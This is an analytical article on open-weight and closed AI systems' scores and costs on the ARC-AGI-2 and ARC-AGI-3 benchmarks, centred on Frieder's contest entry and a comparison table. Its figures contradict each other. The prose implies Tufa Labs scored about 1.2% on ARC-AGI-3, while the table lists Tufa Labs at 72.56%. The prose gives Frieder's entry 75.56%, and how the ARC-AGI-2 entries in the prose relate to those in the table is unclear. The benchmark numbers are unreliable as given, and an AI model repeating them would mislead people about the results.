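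In January, Chollet and colleagues judged that engineering was the main obstacle to reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2, but that reaching it efficiently would require new scientific ideas. Less than a year later, Frieder's entry passed 85% on the leaderboard within the contest's limits, apparently by combining a better open-weight model with a great deal of engineering. Some of the efficiency gain probably came from the base model, Qwen3.8, which Alibaba may have trained with better methods, more puzzles, or both.

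Three solvers ran the same model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, with one GPU and nine hours each. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53% for software that converts the raw grid into objects and spatial relations before the model plans its moves. That is 13.7 times the score of the Tufa Labs software that had won a mid-contest prize, which implies a score of about 1.2% for Tufa Labs. Frieder's entry, whose agents tested their ideas about a game in short bursts of moves, later reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

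Frieder's team had retrained the model to some extent, so not all of the last jump came from software. But the same weights produced both the 1.2% and the 16.53% scores, so synthetic data can't explain that difference. The 1.2% score was also a poor measure of what the model could do.

One open-weight model could support high scores on both benchmarks. General skill at testing ideas and writing programs would explain both of Frieder's results at once. If the system did well on ARC-AGI-2 only because Qwen had trained on similar puzzles, its success on ARC-AGI-3 would need a separate explanation, because practice on grid puzzles should be of limited use in games where the player has to discover the controls and the goal. Qwen may have trained on similar games too.

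### Open and closed scores compared

The table compares open entries with closed models. The cost of running a contest entry depends on the contest's hardware limit. NVARC's run cost $0.20 per task, or about $48 for all 240 tasks. The 2026 entrants had the same four GPUs and 12 hours for ARC-AGI-2, so at unchanged GPU prices their runs would have cost about the same.

| Date | System | Benchmark and set | Score | Cost |
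|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC (open) | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% | $0.20 per task |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 per task |
| 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight), no time limit | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 42.4% | $0.45 per task |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 95.8% | – |
| December 2026 | Fields Model (open) | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | About $0.20 per task |
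| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (closed), standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | 62.7% | $26,000 in total |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed), standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Tufa Labs (open) | ARC-AGI-3, contest games | 72.56% | Nine hours on one GPU |

On ARC-AGI-2, the open winner trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by about 14 points at the end of 2025 but cost an eleventh as much per task. A year later, the open winner was within 5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra. The private and semi-private sets contain different puzzles, but people find them almost equally hard, so the comparison is fair. The comparison is less fair on ARC-AGI-3, because contestants could build software specifically for the benchmark, while the closed models' scores in the table come from the standard harness without the Provider Adapter.

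A 91% score on ARC-AGI-2 from a solver built for that benchmark is weaker evidence of general reasoning than the same score from a model that also proves theorems and fixes software. The solver's score does show that exceeding 90% no longer requires a frontier company's computing budget at test time, so a high score is weaker evidence of exceptional ability than it was in 2025.
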